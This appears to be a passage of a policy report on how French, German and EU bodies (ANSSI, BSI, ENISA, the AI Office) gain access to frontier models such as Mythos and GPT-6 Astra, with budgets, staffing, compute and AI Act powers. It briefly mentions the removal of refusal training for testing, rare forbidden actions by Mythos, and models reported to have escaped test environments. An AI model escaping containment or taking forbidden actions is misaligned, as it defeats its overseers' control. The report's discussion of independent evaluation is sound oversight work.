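The strongest models run on their developers' computers, so ANSSI or the BSI could build an excellent test network and still lack access to them. The developer decides whether and when outsiders may test a closed model, and which version they get. These decisions largely determine what evaluators can find out.

### What each kind of access reveals

The least access a developer can offer is a conversation in which its engineers explain how the model works and what it did in their own tests. A cybersecurity agency can use this information to warn companies early, but it cannot check any of it. Even an honest engineer may describe a test with a serious flaw that nobody at the company has noticed.

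An agency can also open an account and test the public product. This works well for finding out what an ordinary criminal could do, since he would face the same filters, but it is a poor measure of the model's capabilities. When the model refuses to write an attack, the tester cannot tell whether the attack would have worked. If a model refuses nine requests in ten and succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks it accepts, the tester would record a success rate of 6 percent, while an attacker who gets around the refusals would succeed 60 percent of the time.

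The Italian news site STOL reports in *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* that Anthropic's Fable is the generally available version of Mythos, with restricted functions. An agency that tested only Fable would be measuring the effect of the restrictions as well as the model itself.

To measure what a model can do, testers need an interface to a version without safeguards, meaning one with no filters and no training to refuse. Their software can then send it thousands of commands. Anthropic's specialists questioned such a version of Mythos Preview about biological weapons. Ideally, the agency would test the model both with and without safeguards, because the difference between the scores shows how effective the safeguards are.

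Pre-deployment access lets evaluators test a model before its release, and a developer can grant it with or without the model's safeguards. If testers find a serious danger a month before release, the developer can still retrain the model and the government can tell hospitals to update their software. If they find it a month after release, the finding mostly helps to limit the damage.

The United States government gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before public release. The center made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them. The British AI Security Institute tests snapshots of models before their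 wider release, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. A snapshot is the model at one point in its development, so testers should repeat the most important tests on the released version.

Some behaviour is too rare for outsiders to find by testing. If a model takes a forbidden action in one of every 100,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The developer, whose staff and customers use the model all day, may have hundreds of cases on file. An evaluator with access to internal documents could read those files, learn what data the model was trained on and see unpublished test results. Anthropic disclosed some rare forbidden actions in its system card for Mythos Preview, but readers of the card cannot know what the company left out.

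Evaluators have the most freedom when they have the model's weights. They can run the model on their own machines without an internet connection, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and examine its internal calculations. They can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, and the developer never sees their questions. This is the riskiest kind of access for the developer, because a thief who copied the weights could use the model without any safeguards, and nobody could take the copy back.

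### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when it is too late to recall the copies. They also have to test it without the developer's internal documents.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, thinks open models can already do much of what makes Mythos alarming. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same software flaws. He sells a competing product, so his claim needs independent evidence.

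ANSSI could test whether open models can find the kind of flaws that Mythos found. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* mentions two, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. ANSSI could give an open model the old code without revealing where the flaw is, then count how often the model finds it and how many false alarms it raises. The agency would have to choose flaws that became public after the model was trained, because otherwise the answer might be in its training data. If open models did well, Europe would have a more urgent problem than access to Mythos, since criminals can download open models too.

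### How ENISA got Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British institute was able to test the model. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that week that her agency had not been able to test it but had gained some insight into how it works by talking to the developers in person, according to ZDFheute's *Neues KI-Modell*.

Other Europeans had to rely on the British measurements. Campus Cyber (2026), the French cybersecurity hub, concluded in May that Mythos was probably a real advance, but wanted an independent European check. No public body in the EU had the access to Mythos that such a check would require.

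Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwachstellen-KI wirft neue Sicherheitsfragen auf* reported in April that several German agencies also feared losing a source of intelligence. Investigators use software flaws to read encrypted messages, for example between terrorists, and in future perhaps only selected American agencies would know of them. Some of the German interest in Mythos therefore had little to do with safety, and a developer has to consider what else a government might want from its model.

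In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called on the Commission to get the model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Senior Commission officials then went to San Francisco to ask for access in person, as Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données* reports. Anthropic made its offer over the last weekend of May and the press reported it on 1 June, which is probably why some accounts date it to May and others to June.

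The offer came without agreed terms. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use Mythos to find and repair flaws in software. Techzine reports that participants may use the model only for defence. A partner that scans its own software learns how useful Mythos is to a defender, but an evaluator has to let the model attack something, as the British institute did. It is unclear whether the Glasswing terms would allow this.

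The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic would see of European systems. If ENISA sent software to a model on Anthropic's servers, the company could in principle learn that software's weaknesses. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying the priority was a framework that guaranteed secure access.

French member of parliament Patricia Lemoine asked the government where it would draw its red lines (Lemoine, in *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*). Mensch had warned that using Mythos to scan the French army's code would create a dependency nearly impossible to reverse. These are good reasons to keep Mythos away from sensitive systems, but they don't justify forgoing an evaluation, because a test network can consist of invented companies with invented data.

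Anthropic also wanted US government approval before giving any foreign government access. According to Clubic, Washington had already blocked several attempts to admit more partners, on national security grounds. Rhein-Zeitung's *Anthropic sperrt Top-KI-Modell nach Regierungs-Anordnung* (2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had to block access to its best model because the US government feared a security risk.

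The order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off, according to STOL. The company said the government had given no specific reason. It suspected officials feared hackers would bypass Fable's safeguards and gain full use of Mythos's abilities. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, complained in *Dependance Day ?* (2026) that the cut-off was unilateral and came without notice, and used it to argue for more European autonomy.

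Six weeks earlier, at a parliamentary hearing on 30 April, ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, had already warned that a foreign state could use export controls as a "kill switch" for digital services (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). For cloud services, he favours having a trusted European company run the foreign technology.

For an evaluator, the nearest equivalent would be a copy of the weights on European machines. This would suit an evaluator better than a business that needs updates, because an evaluator can keep testing a fixed version. But the US government could forbid the export of the weights as easily as it cut off the service. Only published weights that somebody in Europe has already downloaded are safe from this.

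The United States lifted its ban in early July, but ENISA waited another two months for access. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, a Dutch report, could not explain the delay. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access and says that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved even after the United States eased its restrictions.

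On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic*, and ENISA did not get that version. Business Standard, citing one unnamed person, reported that the British institute did not get it either.

ENISA got access 156 days after the first Mythos announcement. In February, the British institute estimated that the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or roughly 143 days. At that rate, the time horizon would have more than doubled while Europe relied on British and American figures.

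### GPT-6 Astra and the national agencies

OpenAI provided access much more quickly. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about the model's cyber capabilities, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission's spokesman, OpenAI had also given ENISA its other latest models.

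The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI was releasing Astra as a product, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available and faced an American export ban. Access a week after release is also too late to count as pre-deployment access. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. The configuration matters for Astra too, because OpenAI gave up very little by providing access quickly if ENISA got only the version that customers use.

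None of this has visibly reached the national agencies. The BSI had still not tested Mythos in late October, and ANSSI, INESIA and DE-AISI do not appear to have announced access to Mythos 5 or Astra. ANSSI's December opinion on cryptography described no test by the agency, which is consistent with ANSSI lacking the model but does not prove it. ENISA does not seem to have published any findings on either model.

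Techzine reports that Anthropic allows Glasswing partners to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and security teams. If ENISA has similar terms, it could privately tell ANSSI and the BSI about flaws that Mythos discovers. That would help them protect networks, but they still couldn't run their own tests on the model.

### What wins access

Two companies and a handful of agencies are too few to establish what persuades a developer. They do rule out some simple answers.

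Evaluators can get access to models without the legal power to demand it. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos in April, although it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The EU waited until September for access. According to a view relayed by ActuIA, it had preferred to put legal obligations on developers rather than build its own testing capacity.

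The AI Act may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. The Act's obligations for models with systemic risk became enforceable on 2 August, the Commission said it would seek access if necessary, and ENISA had the model less than six weeks later. But Anthropic had already made its offer in May, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. DE-AISI is not a regulator, so it could not apply such pressure itself.

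A good technical reputation gives developers a reason to cooperate with an evaluator. The British institute's specialists look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and help the company strengthen them. Its technical director, Jade Leung, said in April that they had found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute*, Bitkom wants DE-AISI to hire internationally known specialists so that it can deal with Anthropic and OpenAI as an equal. Still, ENISA received two frontier models without a comparable reputation for testing them, and the British institute apparently did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its reputation.

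Being an American ally does not guarantee access to the models. Britain, a close ally, got access first, but France and Germany are also allies, and the June order covered all foreigners. If the US government objects, an American company has to obey, however good the evaluator is and whatever European law requires. Evaluators also need the company's agreement, even when the government does not object.

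The size of the European market probably matters more to a company that wants to sell there. OpenAI was bringing Astra to market when it gave ENISA access, while Anthropic was holding Mythos back and so probably had little reason to worry about losing European customers for it. Competition may also have helped the EU, since Clubic notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber gave it a second possible supplier during the negotiations over Mythos.

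The BSI's half-year of talks with Anthropic is less ambiguous. Contact is evidently not enough if the agency has nothing the developer wants.

### Credibility or obligation

Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, hopes that scientific credibility and its own test benches will bring Inria "more intimate" relations with developers, according to Alliancy. This could work because developers already know how their models perform on public tests and would learn something new from a good private one.

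Such a test is hard to keep private, however. If Inria examines a closed model through the developer's interface, it has to send its questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could store them and use them to train its next model. Inria could ask for a contract that forbids this, or write new variants of the questions each time. Having the weights would solve the problem, but they are the hardest form of access to get.

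Sportisse's approach also leaves the developer in charge of access. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to lend him the next model. An evaluator who knows this may be tempted to soften his conclusions, and readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether he did.

In October Plattner told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that regulation had to go beyond voluntary commitments and promises to be a bit more careful in future, according to onvista's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). She considers the usual political instruments inadequate, so she wants technical rules for identifying AI agents and their owners, and a body to check compliance. She added that developers who fail to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their products might face questions of liability.

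These demands do not include a right to test models before release. Rules on identifying agents would mainly help the BSI trace attacks after they happen. But the checking body would need some access, because establishing that an agent stays within its permissions requires testing it. Liability could also help, because a company that may have to pay for damage has a reason to let a competent outsider look for faults first. Its lawyers might worry, however, that a claimant could later use a critical report in court.

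Sportisse and Plattner could both be right. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can hardly force the engineers to explain an odd result or say which internal tests worried them. Evaluators the engineers respect may get that help, but without a legal right to access, they can lose it as soon as the company changes its mind.

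## Staff, money and computing power

Neither France nor Germany publishes how many people in its cybersecurity agency work on AI. Some of the agencies' staff totals are public, but an agency with many hundreds of staff may have only a handful of AI specialists.

### ANSSI's people and money

In 2025 ANSSI employed 658 people, not counting interns and apprentices. It had 44.2 million euros for everything except salaries. Of this, 16.3 million came from a government amendment in September to help carry out the new national cybersecurity strategy.

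The draft budget for 2026 did not repeat the extra money. Cadic and Vallet (2025), in *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, a Senate opinion on the draft, put ANSSI's non-salary funds at 26.9 million euros, the same as in the original 2025 budget. Full-time posts were to rise from 656 at the start of 2025 to 668. These numbers are not quite comparable with the headcount of 658. An official who works 80 percent of full time all year counts as one person in the headcount but only 0.8 of a post, according to the French government's budget annex, also titled *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*.

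The senators give salary costs only for the whole SGDSN, at 103.9 million euros for 2026. ANSSI has half of the 1,337 posts in this part of the budget, so its share of the salary costs may be about 52 million euros, and its total budget roughly 80 million. These estimates are rough because ANSSI's specialists may cost more than the average employee and some of the 1,337 posts may lie outside the SGDSN.

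ANSSI has worked on AI since 2017, at first mostly on using it to detect attacks. It began looking at the security of AI systems more broadly in 2022. It takes part in research projects and supervises doctoral theses, but it did not start preparing a wider role for its own laboratories in AI security until 2025.

ANSSI's AI specialists also have a lot to do besides evaluation. The agency lists seven priorities for AI. One is to follow the development of INESIA. Others include helping ministries deploy AI (such as Albert, the state's generative AI tool), advising suppliers of security products, and supporting the authorities that enforce the AI Act. If 3 percent of the staff worked on AI, about 20 people would have to cover all seven priorities.

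The agency also cannot easily add staff. According to the Sénat, the draft budget for 2026 created only 18 posts in the whole SGDSN, while the wider budget programme lost seven overall. In July 2025, ANSSI's new team for supervising regulated organisations had five full-time posts, and the number of those organisations may soon reach 15,000. France's court of auditors has recommended planning ANSSI's resources several years ahead, and Cadic and Vallet share its concern. Such a plan would suit AI evaluation, because it is hard to build a team with money that arrives in September and may be gone in January.

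### The BSI's growing budget

The BSI is much larger, with around 1,650 specialists, and its budget is growing fast. According to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the government's draft budget for 2027 would give the BSI 153.7 million euros for its specialist tasks, 58.4 million more than in 2026, and 93.9 million to buy IT equipment and software, an increase of 50.6 million. Neither amount covers salaries.

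The two increases add up to 109 million euros, more than the British AI Security Institute spends in a year. The BSI could therefore pay for a serious evaluation programme if the government wanted one. But Bitkom points out that the budget does not show in detail how the BSI will divide the extra money, and the agency has many other growing tasks. The Bundestag had not yet voted on the draft when Bitkom analysed it in August.

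The equipment money may be easier to turn into evaluation capacity than the money for specialist tasks. A server bought for AI tests can run them once installed, but a consultant hired for six months leaves with much of what they have learned.

### The British budget and the German proposals

The British institute, which deals only with AI, has 66 million pounds a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* converts the institute's budget to just over 76 million euros and puts its staff at more than 250. If the estimate for ANSSI is about right, France spends roughly as much on its entire cybersecurity agency as Britain spends on its AI institute.

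Most German proposals aim for the British level of funding. Pralle and colleagues cite one for 60 million euros a year and another, from Bitkom, for at least 75 million. Bitkom's figure applies from the third year. For the first two years it wants at least 100 million in total, an average of 50 million a year, which makes sense for an institute that still has to hire most of its staff. The British institute spends about 300,000 euros per employee, counting all its costs, including computers. At that rate, 50 million would support about 165 people and 75 million about 250.

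The French research money also has to be divided by the number of years it covers. Inria's evaluation programme has 13.5 million euros, but its announcement did not specify the period. Over three years, that would be 4.5 million a year, or about 6 percent of the British budget. Over five, it would be 2.7 million a year, or less than 4 percent. Comparing the full 13.5 million with the annual British figure would give 18 percent, which is three to five times too high.

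Bitkom would release the German funding in stages, and only as the institute hires people with an international technical reputation. This guards against a problem new authorities often have, which is that they fill posts with whoever is available and then cannot do the work. But good candidates will want to know how much money they can count on, especially candidates for technical director, the post Bitkom wants to fill first. The government could solve this by guaranteeing the director a starting budget for a small team and making only later funding conditional.

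### Why German pay rules matter

A German institute with 75 million euros a year might still be unable to pay enough to attract the people it needs. The *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on preferential treatment, prevents bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Suppose a researcher earns 200,000 euros at a company and a comparable federal post pays 90,000. The institute could not offer her 150,000, even if it had the money and she would accept.

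In June 2026 the Bundestag put the direct staff costs of two additional ordinary posts at BNetzA, one in the highest career grade and one in the grade below, at 211,000 euros a year. That is about 105,000 euros per post for the employer, so the employees earn less. Companies, meanwhile, have been raising their offers. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll platform Rise, which found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had increased by 45 percent since 2023.

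Germany has already made an exception on pay for SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation. SPRIND is a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, and has had its own law since 2023. Section 5 of that law lets the company decide on its own to pay more when there are compelling reasons. Parliament wanted SPRIND to be able to conclude negotiations quickly in fields where employers compete hard for staff. An institute that has to ask a ministry about every unusual salary may lose candidates while it waits for an answer.

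The SPRIND law also loosens the rules on annual budgets. Public bodies normally have to spend their money in the year for which parliament approved it, but SPRIND may manage 30 percent of its federal allocation itself and carry it over. Under the same rule, DE-AISI could carry over up to 18 million euros from an annual budget of 60 million. If a developer postponed a model from November to February, the institute could then keep the money it had set aside for the tests.

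Pralle and colleagues and Bitkom both want DE-AISI to become such a company. Pralle and colleagues stress that the company form is not enough by itself. Parliament would still have to pass a law with the exemption on pay and the right to carry money over, and it is unclear whether Parliament could give an ordinary authority similar freedoms. As the sole owner, the government would stay in control because it could appoint the director, issue instructions and demand information. That is good for accountability, but the company's statutes should stop ministers from using instructions to change a test result.

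If the institute starts inside the BSI and a new company then pays 50% more for the same work, the BSI's best AI specialists will probably apply. DE-AISI would gain experienced people, but Germany would have no more evaluators than before, and the BSI would have fewer people to secure AI products. The exemption adds capacity only if the company uses it mainly to hire from industry, universities and abroad.

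Bitkom expects the mission, the speed of work and the quality of colleagues to matter more to such people than pay, although it still wants DE-AISI to be able to pay above the public scale. It reports that the British institute recruited a founding team of leading researchers and industry experts within 11 weeks, with personal help from the then Prime Minister. In its first phase, DE-AISI can offer outside recruits little beyond an ordinary federal job.

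### Contracts and loans in France

ANSSI depends much less on career civil servants than its German counterpart. Contract staff make up 87 percent of its workforce, civil servants 10 percent and military personnel 3 percent. The agency can therefore hire engineers for specific jobs without waiting for them to pass a civil service examination. The average age of its staff is only 38.

A contract does not guarantee a competitive salary, however. ANSSI still needs an authorised post and money from the SGDSN's payroll. The SGDSN told Cadic and Vallet that its original 2025 budget was not enough to pay all its staff for the whole year, and the government had to add 5 million euros. ANSSI can therefore hardly outbid Mistral AI for a machine-learning researcher.

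INESIA's members can get around some of this by lending each other staff. When one French public body lends an official to another, the lender normally keeps paying her salary, so an Inria researcher could work on an ANSSI project for a year without ANSSI needing a new post. The arrangement suits scientists who want to return to research, but their salaries stay the same, and Inria has one fewer researcher during each loan. Neither ANSSI nor INESIA appears to publish how many people are on loan.

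Agencies can work on a shared project without moving staff between them. In June 2025 ANSSI, PEReN, the data protection authority CNIL and a national cybersecurity research programme started PANAME, which is developing open-source software for checking whether an AI model reveals personal data. Each contributes staff it already has, and all of them can use the result. This works well for building tools over a year or more, but is less suitable for testing a new frontier model within two weeks, because four organisations would have to free the right people at the same time.

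### Computing for closed models

An evaluator who reaches a model through an interface needs fairly little computing power, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The evaluator needs ordinary servers for the simulated network, storage for the records of each attempt, and money for tokens. A single attempt at The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, can use 100 million tokens, which would cost 500 euros at an assumed average price of 5 euros per million. At that rate, comparing two versions of a model properly, with 42 attempts each, would cost 42,000 euros, less than half the direct cost of one BNetzA post.

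ANSSI and the BSI could easily afford this, so a shortage of computers does not explain why neither has published such a test. They more likely lack the staff to design the tests or access to the models.

### Computing for open models

Running an open-weight model in house takes far more equipment. The weights need memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Llama 3.1 405B, which the international network of institutes tested in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them takes at least 11 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the text the model is processing needs some more. In practice, an evaluator would use two servers with eight chips each. Storing each parameter in one byte lets the model fit on a single server, but it can change the model's behaviour slightly, so the evaluator should check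 that the smaller version scores the same.

Retraining the model, for example to stop it refusing requests, takes more hardware. Common methods for retraining all the parameters need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes for this model, which would fill 81 such chips. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, which takes only a few servers.

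Running the tests quickly is also expensive. If two servers process 1,000 tokens a second between them, one attempt using 100 million tokens takes about 28 hours, and 84 attempts take more than three months. To finish in a week, the evaluator would need about 28 servers, which would cost about 11 million euros at an assumed 400,000 euros each. This is 12 percent of the BSI's planned IT purchases for 2027, but more than 40 percent of ANSSI's entire non-salary budget in the 2026 draft. The BSI could buy such a system, while ANSSI would almost certainly have to borrow or share one.

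Both countries have public research supercomputers with suitable chips, such as Jean Zay near Paris and JUPITER in Jülich. These are well suited to running an open model on thousands of questions. They are less suitable for cyber tests, because many scientists share them and operators will not be keen to run attack software alongside other users' work. The evaluator could run only the language model there and keep the simulated network on its own isolated machines. It would also need priority access, as the British institute has on its government's computers, because a place in the ordinary queue is of little use when a new model has just been released.

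Closed weights would need the strictest protection. Bitkom considers secure and powerful infrastructure a condition for getting access to models. A rented cloud may not be secure enough. ANSSI's director explained at his April hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026) that encryption does not keep data secret from the cloud provider, because the provider's machines need the key to process the data. He considers the technologies meant to solve this problem not yet reliable enough for general use. If France ran a developer's weights on a rented machine, the developer would therefore have to trust the cloud company as well as the evaluator.

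Storing a foreign company's model weights on the armed forces' classified computers would be awkward. Both sides would more easily accept a small isolated system that belongs to the evaluator and holds no state secrets. Two servers would be enough to start with for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

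## What the EU AI Office can do itself, and how national results can reach it

The AI Office has one clear advantage over ANSSI and the BSI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a provider that refuses. It is less certain that the Office has enough staff to use that access.

### A unit of about forty people

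Reports of the AI Office's size differ, partly because some cover the whole Office and others only A3, the one of its six units that supervises the most advanced models. The whole Office had about 145 employees in early August, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*. A3 has 37 officials according to tportal's Croatian report *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, and 36 according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35.

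AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people, which would have doubled the unit. But the New York Times still counted only about 40 in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), so AP's 38 was probably the unit's total.

The unit's staff of forty is small for this job. The British AI Security Institute has more than 250 people, and Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. The unit has to watch for four dangers: loss of control, cyber attacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. An even split would give each danger about ten people, and some of them presumably read company documents or prepare legal steps instead of testing models.

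The unit has also had trouble finding staff. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole Office, Lucilla Sioli, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Dagens PS blames the slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, much the same problem DE-AISI faces in Germany. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

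The AI Office may well have more people working full time on frontier models than ANSSI or the BSI, though neither agency publishes a figure. The Office also gained some practice in the joint exercise of July 2025, where it helped run the cyber tests.

### Contractors, scientists and a plan for 2027

The Office can buy some of the skills it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth about 9 million euros, with separate contracts for areas including CBRN risks, cyber attacks and loss of control. Contractors can write tests that the Office's staff would not have time for. No results from these contracts appear to be public, so it is hard to judge what the Office has gained.

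The AI Office can also consult the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission advertised for 60 members in 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel can suggest test methods and warn the Office about a dangerous model. But its members have other jobs and cannot replace a team that spends weeks testing one model.

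The Commission evidently thinks it needs more than this. In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI of 7 July 2026, it promised to support an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which must cover cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission will launch a dedicated call for this capacity, expects it to be working in 2027, and wants it to strengthen third-party assessments for the AI Office. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) adds that it should support independent evaluations before models reach the market.

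This is the best evidence that the Office's present capacity is too small, because the Commission would hardly plan to build capacity it already had. It could also be an opportunity for the national bodies. INESIA itself could not sign a contract with the Commission, but Inria or LNE could, and the BSI could presumably do so for DE-AISI. If these bodies win the work, the AI Office would get French or German expertise through an ordinary contract, which is much simpler than most of the routes in the AI Act.

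### What the Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can ask for the documents the provider must keep, and for any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

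Documents show the Office which tests the developer ran, but the developer chose those tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. For example, a developer that stops a simulated network attack too early can truthfully report that its model failed. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such decisions visible.

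Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. It can do so when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

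The article does not mention a model's weights or a version without safeguards. The Commission could argue that both fall under "appropriate technical means", since nobody can properly measure abilities that a model's safeguards block. The developer could reply that the law covers only the model on the market, not a version without safeguards that was never released there. Until the Commission requests this kind of access, nobody knows how much the article gives in practice.

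Under Article 93 the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A fine can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

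The Office's powers are weakest before a model's release, when an evaluator could do the most good. The Act generally exempts testing before release, and the New York Times concluded that this made enforcement unclear in the case of the attack on Hugging Face. tportal nonetheless expects the powers to let regulators step in just before companies put a more powerful model on the market. The Office can ask a developer for early access, and a company that wants to sell in Europe may agree, but the Office's authority to insist would be much less certain if the company refused.

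### How the Commission has used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and summarise their training data. Separate requests concerned security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release.

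According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the Office investigates an AI system rather than a model, a company does not have to answer a simple request but may be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information. This difference has not mattered so far because the companies answered.

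ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, after their models escaped from test environments. The Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon that month that the Office was analysing the answers. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

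This is a good argument for testing models as well as questioning their developers, because a company cannot accurately describe to the Office something it has not noticed.

Virkkunen also described the use of outside testers as an obligation under the AI Act, which simplifies the law a little. Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulated attacks, but the explicit requirement to bring in independent evaluators is in the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Most leading Western developers have signed it, although Meta refused.

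The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond questions yet. There is no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 93 measure. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders calling for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their own test results.

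The Office is still working out how the most intrusive evaluations should be done. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with nearly the same access as employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks, among other things, how long such access should last, who could grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a company may delay publication. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

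One of the Office's questions is how to take account of an evaluator's unpublished work. The answer matters to ANSSI and the BSI, which would have little to show if the Office recognised only published evaluations. If the Office accepts confidential ones, somebody it trusts will have to read them.

### ENISA as a tester

ENISA is the EU body known to have access to the strongest American models. It began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after long negotiations over Mythos. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* calls this one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act, which it says lets regulators examine models directly.

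Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 92, not Article 55, gives the Commission and the AI Office the power to examine a model. ENISA's specialists could use that power only if the Commission appointed them as experts.

ENISA almost certainly got the model by agreement rather than through the Commission's powers under the Act. Anthropic made its offer before those powers took effect, and the Commission's spokesman cited no article of the Act, attributing ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to Business Standard. A company can end a voluntary arrangement, or leave out the next version as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, without breaking the law.

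ENISA's mandate comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* summarises this mandate as helping EU institutions and member states withstand cyber threats and assess how digital risks develop. Testing a model fits that description, but ENISA cannot order the model's developer to do anything. Its only fixed place in the AI Act's institutions is a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, where companies, researchers and civil society advise the Commission. It has had little more than 100 permanent staff in recent years, most of whom work on other subjects, such as certification and support for national agencies.

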